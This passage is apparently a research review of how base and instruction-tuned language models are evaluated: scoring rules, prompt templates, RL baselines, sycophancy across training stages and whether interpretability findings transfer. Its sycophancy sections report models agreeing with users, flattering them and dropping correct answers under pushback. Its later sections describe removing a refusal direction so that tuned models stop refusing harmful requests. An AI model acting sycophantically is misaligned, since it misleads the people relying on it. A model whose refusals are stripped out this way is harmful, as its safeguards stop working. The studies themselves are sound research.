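
Answer probability and the cloze formulation were most useful for the small models. Accuracy and lettered options were more competitive for the larger ones, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models learn the lettered format during training. Using five examples and several prompt wordings was a good choice at both scales. Qian and colleagues call the differences between scales suggestive because there were only three larger models.

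Even with five examples in the prompt, other choices in the setup can reverse a conclusion. The two setups that ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders both used five examples and several prompt wordings. MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, fell from first place to last, while two machine-translated datasets moved from the bottom to the top.

Qian and colleagues warn that an informative signal is not necessarily a valid measure of a model's quality. Answer probability is an example. Suppose a model learns to write one of four letters after "Answer:" but picks among them at random. Its answer probability rises from nearly zero to 0.25, while its accuracy stays at 25%. Answer probability could therefore score well on monotonicity, because it rises steadily, and on non-randomness, because the study sets its chance level at zero, even though the model has learned only the format.

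This does not show that answer probability won for that reason, since it also won 92% of comparisons on ranking consistency, which does not depend on a chance level. But conditional answer probability, which removes the effect of answer mass, did worse than answer probability in the Norwegian tests, where the researchers could compare the two. Answer probability may therefore partly track the model's growing tendency to answer.

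Changing how scores are calculated can also improve results on the three criteria without adding information. On non-randomness, taking a model's best score over several prompt wordings beat taking the average in 80% of comparisons. Qian and colleagues explain that the highest of several noisy scores is above their average even when a model is guessing, but the chance level was based on a single prompt.

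### Templates and baselines in reinforcement learning

In one form of reinforcement learning, a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Researchers sometimes apply this directly to a base model and report the rise in its score as a gain in reasoning. The size of the gain depends on how well the prompt got the base model to perform the task before training.

Liu and colleagues tested this with templates, which are fixed texts that surround a question. The R1 template, from the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reasoning, so it combines a text frame with a supplied start. The Qwen template uses a chat format with an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen base models under different prompts,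 mostly as averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

The 7B model can do the mathematics, since it solved 69% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the question. But the R1 template did help other base models, making the Llama and DeepSeek models more likely to answer the question instead of continuing it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models were trained on questions joined to their answers. If so, a question alone would already resemble the start of a training example. Even solved examples, which usually help base models, made the two Qwen models perform worse.

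They then trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning under each template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Relative to the scores in the table, the gains were about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the question alone. With the R1 template, much of the training served to recover an ability that the template had suppressed.

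In the essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that weak baselines affected much of this research. They examined seven widely discussed papers and found that most gave the original models lower scores than official or standardised evaluations did. Some of the trained models scored below the properly tested originals. One of the papers reported that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for rewarding correct answers. Chandak and colleagues say that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outscore the original model prompted with solved examples, which needs no training.

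This comparison uses scores from two different evaluations, and a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score as well. Researchers need to test both models in the same way to find out how much of a gain is real.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated answers from several released pairs of base and trained models and scored the same outputs with different programs. Some programs looked for the answer only in a box, which is made with a LaTeX command common in mathematics. Lyu's own program also accepted an answer stated in the text.

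For four pairs of 7B models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points with the copied programs but 4.0 points with Lyu's program, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. The models usually stated their answers in ordinary text before training and more often put them in the box afterwards. When other language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's program, format accounted for 77% of the reported gain.

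This share fell from 86% with a plain prompt to 79% when the prompt asked for a box. In a pilot test of one pair on MMLU, a different prompt reduced it to 31%. With that prompt, Lyu's program could find no answer in 45% of the base model's outputs, and most of the gain it measured came from the trained model stating an answer at all. So even a program that reads answers fairly can count a greater tendency to answer as an improvement.

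For a pair of 32B models with a different training method, the share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. That base model already used the box when the prompt asked for it. Lyu ran new prompts and did not reproduce the original papers' evaluations, so the 82% does not estimate how much published gains overstate the improvement.

Researchers disagree about how much real improvement remains. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which introduced some of the models that Lyu tested, describes the improvement as genuine and says that training does more than rerank answers the model could already give. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that the method works but reports that several well-known gains shrink or disappear when the two models have the same prompts, computing budgets and versions of the test. Both can be right,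 because training can improve a model's answers and also make it more likely to give them in the expected form.

### Can the prompt supply the behaviour it is supposed to reveal?

A prompt strong enough to make a base model answer may also help it find the answer. How much this matters depends on the claim. Results from a prompt with five solved examples can't support the claim that a model tends to answer questions without help. A strong prompt is acceptable for testing whether the model has some piece of information, as long as the prompt doesn't contain that information.

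Leaks can be subtle. The answer to the solved question about Canada is Ottawa, which is less famous than Toronto, just as Canberra is less famous than Sydney. If every example followed this pattern, a model could learn to choose the less famous city and get Australia right without knowing its capital. Adding France, whose capital is also its largest city, would break the pattern. The researcher could also check whether the model wrongly prefers Lyon to Paris.

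Another risk is that models tend to copy the labels of examples that closely resemble the test question, as Long and colleagues found. The models they tested performed worse with similar examples from the wrong classes than with randomly chosen examples. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), base models had to label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. Several of the models were right 90 to 100% of the time without examples, but when examples were given, their labels could override the meaning of the description.

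Shuffling the labels among the examples is a useful control because it removes the correct pairing but keeps the questions, the label set and the format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) used it on two models that process audio. Shuffling did not affect how often the models followed the required format, but it made their speech transcriptions worse. The examples could therefore elicit the right format without the right content.

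If a model does well with shuffled labels, it cannot have learned the correct pairing from the prompt. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a large model may learn the wrong pairing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gave 32 shuffled examples to models that process images. Accuracy fell from 81.1% without examples to 57.5% with them for the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, but barely changed for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model's fall does not mean that it lacked the ability, since it did much better without examples.

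Examples from another task don't teach the model a false pairing, but they may lead it to perform the wrong task. In the same study, examples about the colours of animals raised a 32B model's accuracy on a counting task by 2.5 points over no examples, while examples from the other non-counting tasks lowered it. For the Canberra question, a researcher could use other questions whose answers are cities, such as which city hosted a particular Olympic Games.

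The table shows how these controls might work together. The numbers are invented.

| Solved examples | Answer mass | Canberra's share of the answer mass |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| correct capitals of other countries | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| the same countries with their capitals shuffled | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Olympic host cities | 0.88 | 0.77 |

All three sets of examples greatly raise the answer mass, but Canberra's share changes little. The examples seem to have revealed a preference the model already had, and the renormalised figure of 0.75 from the original prompt was a fair guide to it. If the share had risen to 0.95 with correct capitals but stayed near 0.5 in the other two rows, the correct examples would probably have supplied part of the answer.

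Text supplied as the start of the model's response needs similar care. For example, "Answer: The capital is not Sydney but" would make "Canberra" very likely, but it would also give away most of the answer. The "Okay" opening that Wang, Dravid and colleagues used with Olmo-3-7B gave no such hint.

Choosing the prompt can also introduce bias. Reporting the most accurate of 20 prompts inflates the score for the same reason that taking the maximum over prompt wordings did in Qian and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues instead chose each model's template by how often the model tried to answer, whether or not the answer was right. A researcher can similarly choose a prompt by its answer mass on a separate set of questions, then measure accuracy once with that prompt.

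## Do behavioural findings about base models hold for instruction-tuned ones?

Instruction tuning often preserves a base model's preference between two given answers, but it can greatly change how often the model answers, agrees or refuses. Many published comparisons cannot separate these two effects because they change the prompt and the scoring rule along with the model.

### Separating the model from the prompt and the scoring

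*Global PIQA* scores base models by log-probability and tuned models by the text they write, and it also gives them different prompts. If a tuned model scores eight points higher than its base version, the gain could come from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompt or the scoring rule.

A crossed design separates the effects of the model, the prompt and the scoring method. The researcher gives both prompts to both models and scores each combination in both ways, which produces eight results. The accuracies below are invented.

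| Prompt | Scoring rule | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain text | probabilities of the listed answers | 62% | 63% |
| plain text | generated answer | 35% | 58% |
| chat format | probabilities of the listed answers | 58% | 64% |
| chat format | generated answer | 20% | 70% |

The usual comparison is between 62% and 70%, a gain of eight points. Within a row, only the weights differ, and the gain is 1, 23, 6 or 50 points, depending on the row. In this example, tuning hardly changed which listed answer the model ranks first, but it made the model far more likely to write a correct answer that the scoring program can find. Comparing rows for one model shows the effect of the prompt or the scoring rule. Switching from probabilities to generated answers in plain text lowers the base model's score by 27 points and the tuned model's by only 5.

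The measured effect of tuning here depends on when the researcher changes the weights relative to everything else. In the move from 62% to 70%, changing the weights adds 1 point if it is done first and 50 points if it is done last. Reporting the answer mass for each combination would help explain the low scores, since a model that scores 20% may be choosing badly or hardly answering.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) crossed two of the three factors. They ran 13 base and tuned models in both plain text and a chat format, and read the probabilities of the answer letters in every case. Among other things, they measured the gap in logits between a model's top two answer letters, which was much larger in tuned models than in base models. For the tuned versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, the gap was about the same in both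 formats, so the increase came from the weights. For Mistral's tuned version, it was 5 to 8 logits in plain text and 14 to 16 in the chat format, so a researcher who tested that model only in the chat format would have attributed to training an effect partly caused by the prompt.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) matched the wording of its prompts between Llama-3.1-8B and the tuned version, but used the chat format only for the tuned model, so the comparison did not control for prompt format.

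The way a model generates its answers can matter as much as the prompt. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report that base models often beat their tuned versions at mathematics. On GSM8K without solved examples, the base model Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems, and its tuned version scored 32.7 points lower. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. However, each of the base model's attempts began with a different one of its most probable first tokens, while the tuned model's attempts were ordinary random samples, which may all begin the same way. The base model's method, CoT decoding (Wang and Zhou, 2024), guarantees varied openings, which matters because a base model's accuracy can depend heavily on how its response begins, as it did for Olmo-3-7B. Munjal and colleagues left testing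 CoT decoding on tuned models to future work. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 3.9 points (95.4% against 91.5%).

The results also depended on the scoring program. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B was 10.8 points ahead of the tuned version when scored with one program and 0.8 points ahead with another. On a test of medical calculations, the two largest advantages for base models, 33 and 23 points, are doubtful because the two base models, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. This looks like a mistake in the table.

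### Ranking statements and answering questions

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They tested 45 base and 50 tuned models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets.

They measured accuracy in two ways. For *statement ranking*, another language model turned each option into a sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The tested model then scored each sentence separately, and its choice was the one with the lowest perplexity:

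$$\text{perplexity} = P(s)^{-1/N}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of the sentence and $N$ is its number of tokens, so this ranking is the same as length normalisation. For *prompted accuracy*, the prompt contained the question, all its options and an instruction to write only the letter of the correct option. The model could write up to 15 tokens, and a program searched them for an answer.

Statement-ranking accuracy rose slowly with model size and was nearly the same for base and tuned models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, from often below the statement-ranking score in small models to well above it in large ones. Prompted accuracy overtook statement-ranking accuracy at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models.

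Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly makes a model's answers match its existing preferences better, without changing the preferences themselves much. The statement-ranking results support the claim that the preferences change little. They are a fair test of this because base and tuned models scored the same sentences by the same rule.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 41 models. In the stories it uses, one character moves an object while another is either present or absent. The text stops before naming a place, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible places. Models were right 56.4% of the time on average and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about 8 points,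 but instruction tuning made no significant difference. The analysis pooled all the models instead of pairing each tuned model with its own base version, so it could have missed a small effect. Kauf and colleagues (2024), whom Bondielli and colleagues cite, also concluded that log-probabilities are a reliable guide to how plausible a sentence is in both base and instruction-tuned models.

The claim that tuning improves the *expression* of these preferences is harder to support, partly because the prompts differed. Base models got an unfinished sentence to complete with the letter of the correct answer, while tuned models got a direct question, in a chat format where one was available. The point at which tuned models overtake their statement-ranking score therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt. Even small changes to the prompt could matter a lot. In early trials, adding a space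 after the final colon led several base models to end the text without answering.

A control experiment on 51 models used the base-model prompt for both base and instruction-tuned models. It compared scoring by generated answers with scoring by the perplexity of each option, measured after the question and the full list of options. Accuracy rose with model size at similar rates under both methods, with no significant difference between the slopes ($p = 0.58$). This suggests that the steep rise in prompted accuracy comes from showing the model the question and the options together, since the rise also appears when the model doesn't have to generate an answer. But the experiment was designed to compare scoring methods, so it does not show how much of the tuned models' advantage came from their prompts.

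Clearer expression of the same preferences also cannot explain why large models do so much better when prompted. A model that prefers the false statement about Sydney would still give the wrong answer. The prompt must draw out something that statement ranking misses. One likely reason is that the model can compare the options when it sees them together. Another is that perplexity depends on how natural a sentence sounds, so a familiar falsehood can rank above an awkwardly worded truth. For most models, the average difference in perplexity between the first and second choice was close to zero, so small differences in wording could change the result.

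The explanation fits small models better. They often rank the right statement first but fail to pick its letter, and tuning could help them pick it. Outputs that gave more than one answer, for example by repeating the list of options, counted as errors, so some of the base models' low prompted scores may reflect a failure to give one clear answer. Counting these errors for each model would show how many of the low scores they explain.

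### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Researchers commonly score base models by the probabilities of the answer letters. If they apply the same rule to a tuned model, the letter it favours as its first token may differ from the answer it then writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens in six tuned models. They compared the most probable letter at the first position with the answer that a trained classifier identified in the model's written response. The table gives their results on MMLU when the models were instructed to give only a single letter.

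| Tuned model | Answers that disagree | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Here too, similar accuracies conceal disagreement. For Mistral-7B v0.1 they differ by less than a point, although about one answer in seven changes.

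Refusals caused some of the disagreement, especially on survey questions about public issues. Llama-2-7B refused about half of these questions, and its first-token and written answers differed in up to 66% of cases. It also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios. Renormalising over the answer letters would make a model that declines to state an opinion appear to have one. Refusals can also lower answer mass, but unlike a base model's continuation with another exam question, a refusal is a response to the request, and a safety researcher may want to count it.

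A format example can also skew a tuned model's first-token answers. When the prompt included a dummy question answered "C", the first-token method gave C as Llama-2-70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text*, by most of the same researchers, found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt. The two were about equally robust where they usually agreed, as they did for Mistral.

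First-token scoring can still work for tuned models if the prompt is suitable and the researcher checks some written answers. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and supplied "Answer:" as the start of the model's reply, which left no room for a preamble. The letter that tuned models wrote matched the most probable letter in at least 98% of cases on every dataset. Among all models, base and tuned, the lowest match rate was 89%, for the base model Mistral-7B on MMLU in the chat format, mainly because it often wrote no letter. This comparison covers only short answers, and a model that reasoned at length might reach a different answer.

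### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when the user is wrong. Many researchers attribute it to the training stage that rewards responses people prefer, because people often prefer responses that agree with them. If base models are already sycophantic, changing that stage will not be enough to remove the behaviour.

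*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested whether models agree with a user's stated opinion. Each test item gave a short biography of a user, including an opinion, and then asked a two-choice question on the same subject. Anthropic's large pretrained models already had a strong tendency to agree with the user, and training on human feedback neither strengthened nor removed it. The pretrained models' agreement was surprising because nothing in the prompt showed that the assistant shared the user's views, so a good predictor of text should have been unsure which answer the assistant would give.

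A 2023 rerun on OpenAI's models, using the questions about natural language processing research, gave a different result. On these questions, 50% means no tendency to agree with the user. The base models davinci and the newer davinci-002 gave the user's view average probabilities of 53.7% and 53.5%. Some tuned models agreed strongly, but others did not. An earlier, quicker run had produced 95% for text-davinci-002 and 93% for text-davinci-003, but only 60% for text-davinci-001 and 53% for davinci-instruct-beta.

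Three explanations for the conflict came up in the discussion that followed.

Perez and colleagues counted how often the user's view was more probable than the alternative, while the rerun averaged the probability of the user's view. The two statistics can differ greatly. A model that gives the user's view a probability of 0.55 on every item has an average of 55%, but it favours the user on 100% of items. Recalculating the rerun with the original statistic gave very similar results, so the choice of statistic did not cause the discrepancy.

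The original prompts ended with the assistant saying "I believe the best answer is", which the rerun had left out. Adding it changed the results slightly, raising davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowering davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%.

Anthropic's "pretrained" model might already have learned to imitate a helpful assistant, if it had been trained to reproduce how it behaves when given a prompt full of polite conversations. Perez replied that the paper had not used this technique. That rules out the explanation on the author's word, without a new experiment.

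Why the two sets of results differed remained unknown, but they came from different companies' models, so a difference in training data could explain it. Perez and colleagues had suggested that pretrained models might learn to agree from online discussions between people with similar views. Asking each question without the biography would be a useful further control, because a model might choose the user's answer for reasons unrelated to the user.

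### Newer tests across the stages of training

Researchers can now test the same open model after each training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses on three tests. The preference training stage teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models rate more highly.

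| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agreeing with the user's opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
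| flattering or indirect advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because most of it is present before that stage. This conclusion depends largely on comparisons between tuned versions, which received the same prompts and scoring. The base models' scores warrant more cautious interpretation.

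The opinion test used the items from Perez and colleagues. The models wrote free-form answers, another language model judged whether each answer sided with the user, and the researchers discarded unclear ones, which has much the same effect as renormalising. A score of 72% therefore means that the base model usually agreed with the user when it took a clear position, but does not show how often it took one. The score is well above davinci's 54%, though the scoring differs. Training data may also have contributed to the gap, since the OLMo 3 developers added instruction data to a late stage of base training.

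When tested on whether they give up correct answers, base models look more sycophantic than their tuned versions. But when an objection followed the model's answer, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer should change. Tuned models received the objection as an ordinary message. That label may partly explain the base models' higher scores.

In the advice test, the measured effect of instruction tuning depends heavily on whether failed responses are counted. Only 15% to 48% of the base models' responses were coherent and addressed the user's situation. When Yang and colleagues counted every response to open-ended questions, the OLMo 3 base model avoided giving direct guidance in 35% of them, compared with 89% after instruction tuning. Among coherent responses, the base figure rose to 59%, which cut the apparent effect of tuning from 54 percentage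 points to 30. Filtering makes the responses more comparable, but a base model may respond coherently to only certain kinds of question, so the remaining sample may not be representative.

Another part of the same test could easily have produced a false finding. Models read posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had to label each writer "at fault" or "not at fault". The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault. The SmolLM3 base model answered "not at fault" in 0.2% of cases and the OLMo 3 base model in 99.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that each model gave nearly the same label whatever the post contained, so the rates don't show that SmolLM3 is frank or that OLMo 3 is sycophantic. Checking the answer mass would not have revealed the problem, because almost every response contained a valid label and the answer mass was therefore close to one.

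*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) also found more sycophancy after tuning. When prompts attributed a wrong claim to several authorities, the base model Llama-3.0-8B accepted it in 61% or 62% of cases, depending on the order of the prompt, and its tuned version accepted it in 91% to 96%.

### How far a claim moves the model

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on both how strongly a claim influences the model and how strongly the model favoured its original answer. They measure the latter by the *lead*, the logit difference between the original answer and the claimed one before anyone makes the claim. The *push* is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The model switches to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

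In the Canberra example, the base model's lead for Canberra over Sydney is 1.1. If the claim "I think the answer is Sydney" has a push of 1.5, the model switches to Sydney. Suppose that after tuning the lead is 6 and the push is 3. The tuned model keeps the right answer, even though the claim influenced it twice as much. A researcher who counted changed answers would conclude that tuning had made the model less sycophantic.

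In the real models, instruction tuning and later training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the runner-up by 2 to 20, depending on the model and dataset. A claim in the question changed fewer of the tuned models' answers than of their base versions' answers, but it shifted the answer scores at least as much. The larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct.

Yao and colleagues varied the speaker and wording of claims to see which ones influenced models most. For each model and dataset, they made ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger. The direction of the difference was the same in the base model and its final tuned version in 196 of 200 cases, but the size was less consistent. In base models, a claim by a professor or the user pushed the model toward the named option only about one logit more than the neutral sentence "One of the listed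 options is B" did. In the final versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this difference was two to four logits, while in Llama-3.1 it hardly changed. Much of a base model's apparent deference is therefore a reaction to seeing a letter in the prompt, and a study without the neutral sentence would overestimate that deference.

These patterns held in larger models. The 70B Llama-3.1 base model was less firm in its answers than the 8B instruction-tuned model.

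The results differed in conversation, where the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Tuned models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and 6% to 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. When the user instead named a wrong answer, tuned models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came before the question. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during base training and to give in to objections during later training.

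The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker, because a base model may not be taking part in a conversation. The researchers placed base models in the chat formats of their tuned versions, and had to leave out OLMo-2 because its base model stopped answering with a letter after the objection. The others may have kept their answers because they tend to repeat a letter already in the text, not because they resisted pressure. The high scores that Yang and colleagues found for base models on a similar test also show how much the set-up matters. The objections in that test always named an alternative answer, and with a named alternative, the Llama-3.1 base model in the study by Yao and colleagues switched about half the time.

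The difference between the two behaviours explains why tests of single questions and tests of conversations give different results. It does not explain the original conflict over Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models, because both sides used single questions from the same set. That conflict could still be explained if OpenAI's models favoured particular answers more strongly to begin with, but testing this would require each model's answers without the user's biography.

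## Do findings about the internals of base models hold after instruction tuning?

Researchers who find a circuit in a base model usually hope it also explains the tuned model that people use. Often the same components matter in both models, and some still work when moved from one to the other. The size of an effect is less likely to carry over, and it is easy to measure wrongly when the tuned model answers the question and the base model mostly writes something else.

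"The same mechanism" can mean three different things:

- *Overlap*: the same components matter in both models.
- *Transplant*: a part copied from one model works in the other.
- *Effect size*: the same intervention changes both models' outputs by the same amount.

A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a head might be important in both models, but each model's version might write its output in a form that only that model's later layers can use.

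### Do the same components matter?

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

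| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored about zero. The 72 heads therefore account for most of the performance in all four models, but for less than half of the 16-point gain in the two arithmetic models. A new search in those two models found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the original ones. Vicuna is the only model here tuned on conversations, and its accuracy hardly changed, so it provides little evidence about how tuning improves a skill.

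In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) chose a task on which tuning greatly changes behaviour. A typical prompt is "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Three base models followed the false claim in 65% to 87% of prompts, but their tuned versions did so in only 22% to 37%. Even so, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. The connections between components changed more. Of the top 50 connections, the base and tuned models shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen.

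Individual neurons overlap even less. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) lists the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in two pairs of base and tuned models. The models in each pair shared only 17 to 58 of these neurons per task, although the neurons stayed concentrated in the same layers. The paper concludes that tuning replaces the circuit. But if many neurons do similar work, small changes to the weights can change which ones rank in the top 200 without changing the computation.

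*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used patching to map the layers and token positions where a model uses a stored fact to judge a statement true or false. For Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version, the maps had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. These correlations show that the locations match but not that the effects are equally strong, because the paper rescaled each map to its own range and set the lower half to zero. One tuned Mistral model had a correlation of −0.08 on one dataset. It gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements, so patching could not locate the facts.

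Overlap can also decline during tuning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that task circuits in Mistral-7B shifted substantially as tuning proceeded, so a list of components compiled before tuning can become outdated.

### Moving parts between the models

Pandere and colleagues expect tools developed on base models to work on the tuned versions, because the important heads are the same in both. They did not test this, but other studies have, with mixed results.

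Prakash and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same prompt and copied attention head outputs from the tuned model into the base model. Copying only the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic-tuned models. The base model can therefore use the tuned model's version of this information. The experiment leaves open whether tuning improved those heads or only the input they receive from earlier layers.

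Du and colleagues copied activations between the base and tuned models, in both directions, on their true-or-false task. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning preserves the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

They also moved *directions* from base models to tuned ones. A direction is a vector added to a model's activations, or removed from them, to change a behaviour. Researchers usually compute one by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. The direction separating true from false statements transferred well. On statements about cities, the base model's direction changed the judgements of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an effect of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.88 for the tuned model's own direction.

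The refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, mostly did not transfer. The table shows the share of requests each tuned model refused.

| Tuned model | Harmful: no change | Harmful: own direction removed | Harmful: base direction removed | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
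| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Qwen is a partial exception, because removing the base direction eliminated most of its refusals. An intermediate version of Llama, tuned only on example responses, also refused 85% of harmless requests when Du and colleagues added the base direction.

Transfer from tuned to base models works better. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction, including one taken from the chat model, made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not in LLaMA 1 7B, so tuning may have changed LLaMA's refusal mechanism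 more.

These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. A base model may be able to refuse when given a strong refusal signal but rarely produce that signal itself. If it seldom refuses, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect the requests' subject matter, so its own "refusal direction", computed from that difference, would represent refusal poorly.

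The same group tested sparse autoencoders in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked almost as well on the chat versions as the chat models' own dictionaries, except on unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total. The dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B did not transfer to the chat version. A successful transfer shows that the two models' activations are similar overall, but a feature could still affect the two models' outputs differently.

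Even a large overlap does not guarantee that a circuit will transfer. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in the prompt shifts a model's numerical estimate. Base and tuned models shared about 65% of their most important 5% of connections. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, its own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect of a low number, but the tuned model's top 5% recovered only 29%. Transfer was often much better for high numbers.

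### Is the effect the same size?

Pandere and colleagues disabled the five heads in each model that did most to make it follow the false claim. The table shows how much less often each model then followed the claim, in absolute terms and as a share of the original rate.

| Family | Base: original rate | Base: fall in points | Base: share lost | Tuned: original rate | Tuned: fall in points | Tuned: share lost |
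|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% | 31 | 46% | 26.3% | 10 | 38% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 41 | 64% | 22.0% | 12 | 55% |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 83 | 95% | 36.9% | 34 | 92% |

The heads have similar effects in the base and tuned models when measured as a share of the rate at which each model originally followed the claim. In percentage points, the heads seem to matter two to three times as much in the base models, but the tuned models followed the claim less often to begin with, so their rates had less room to fall.

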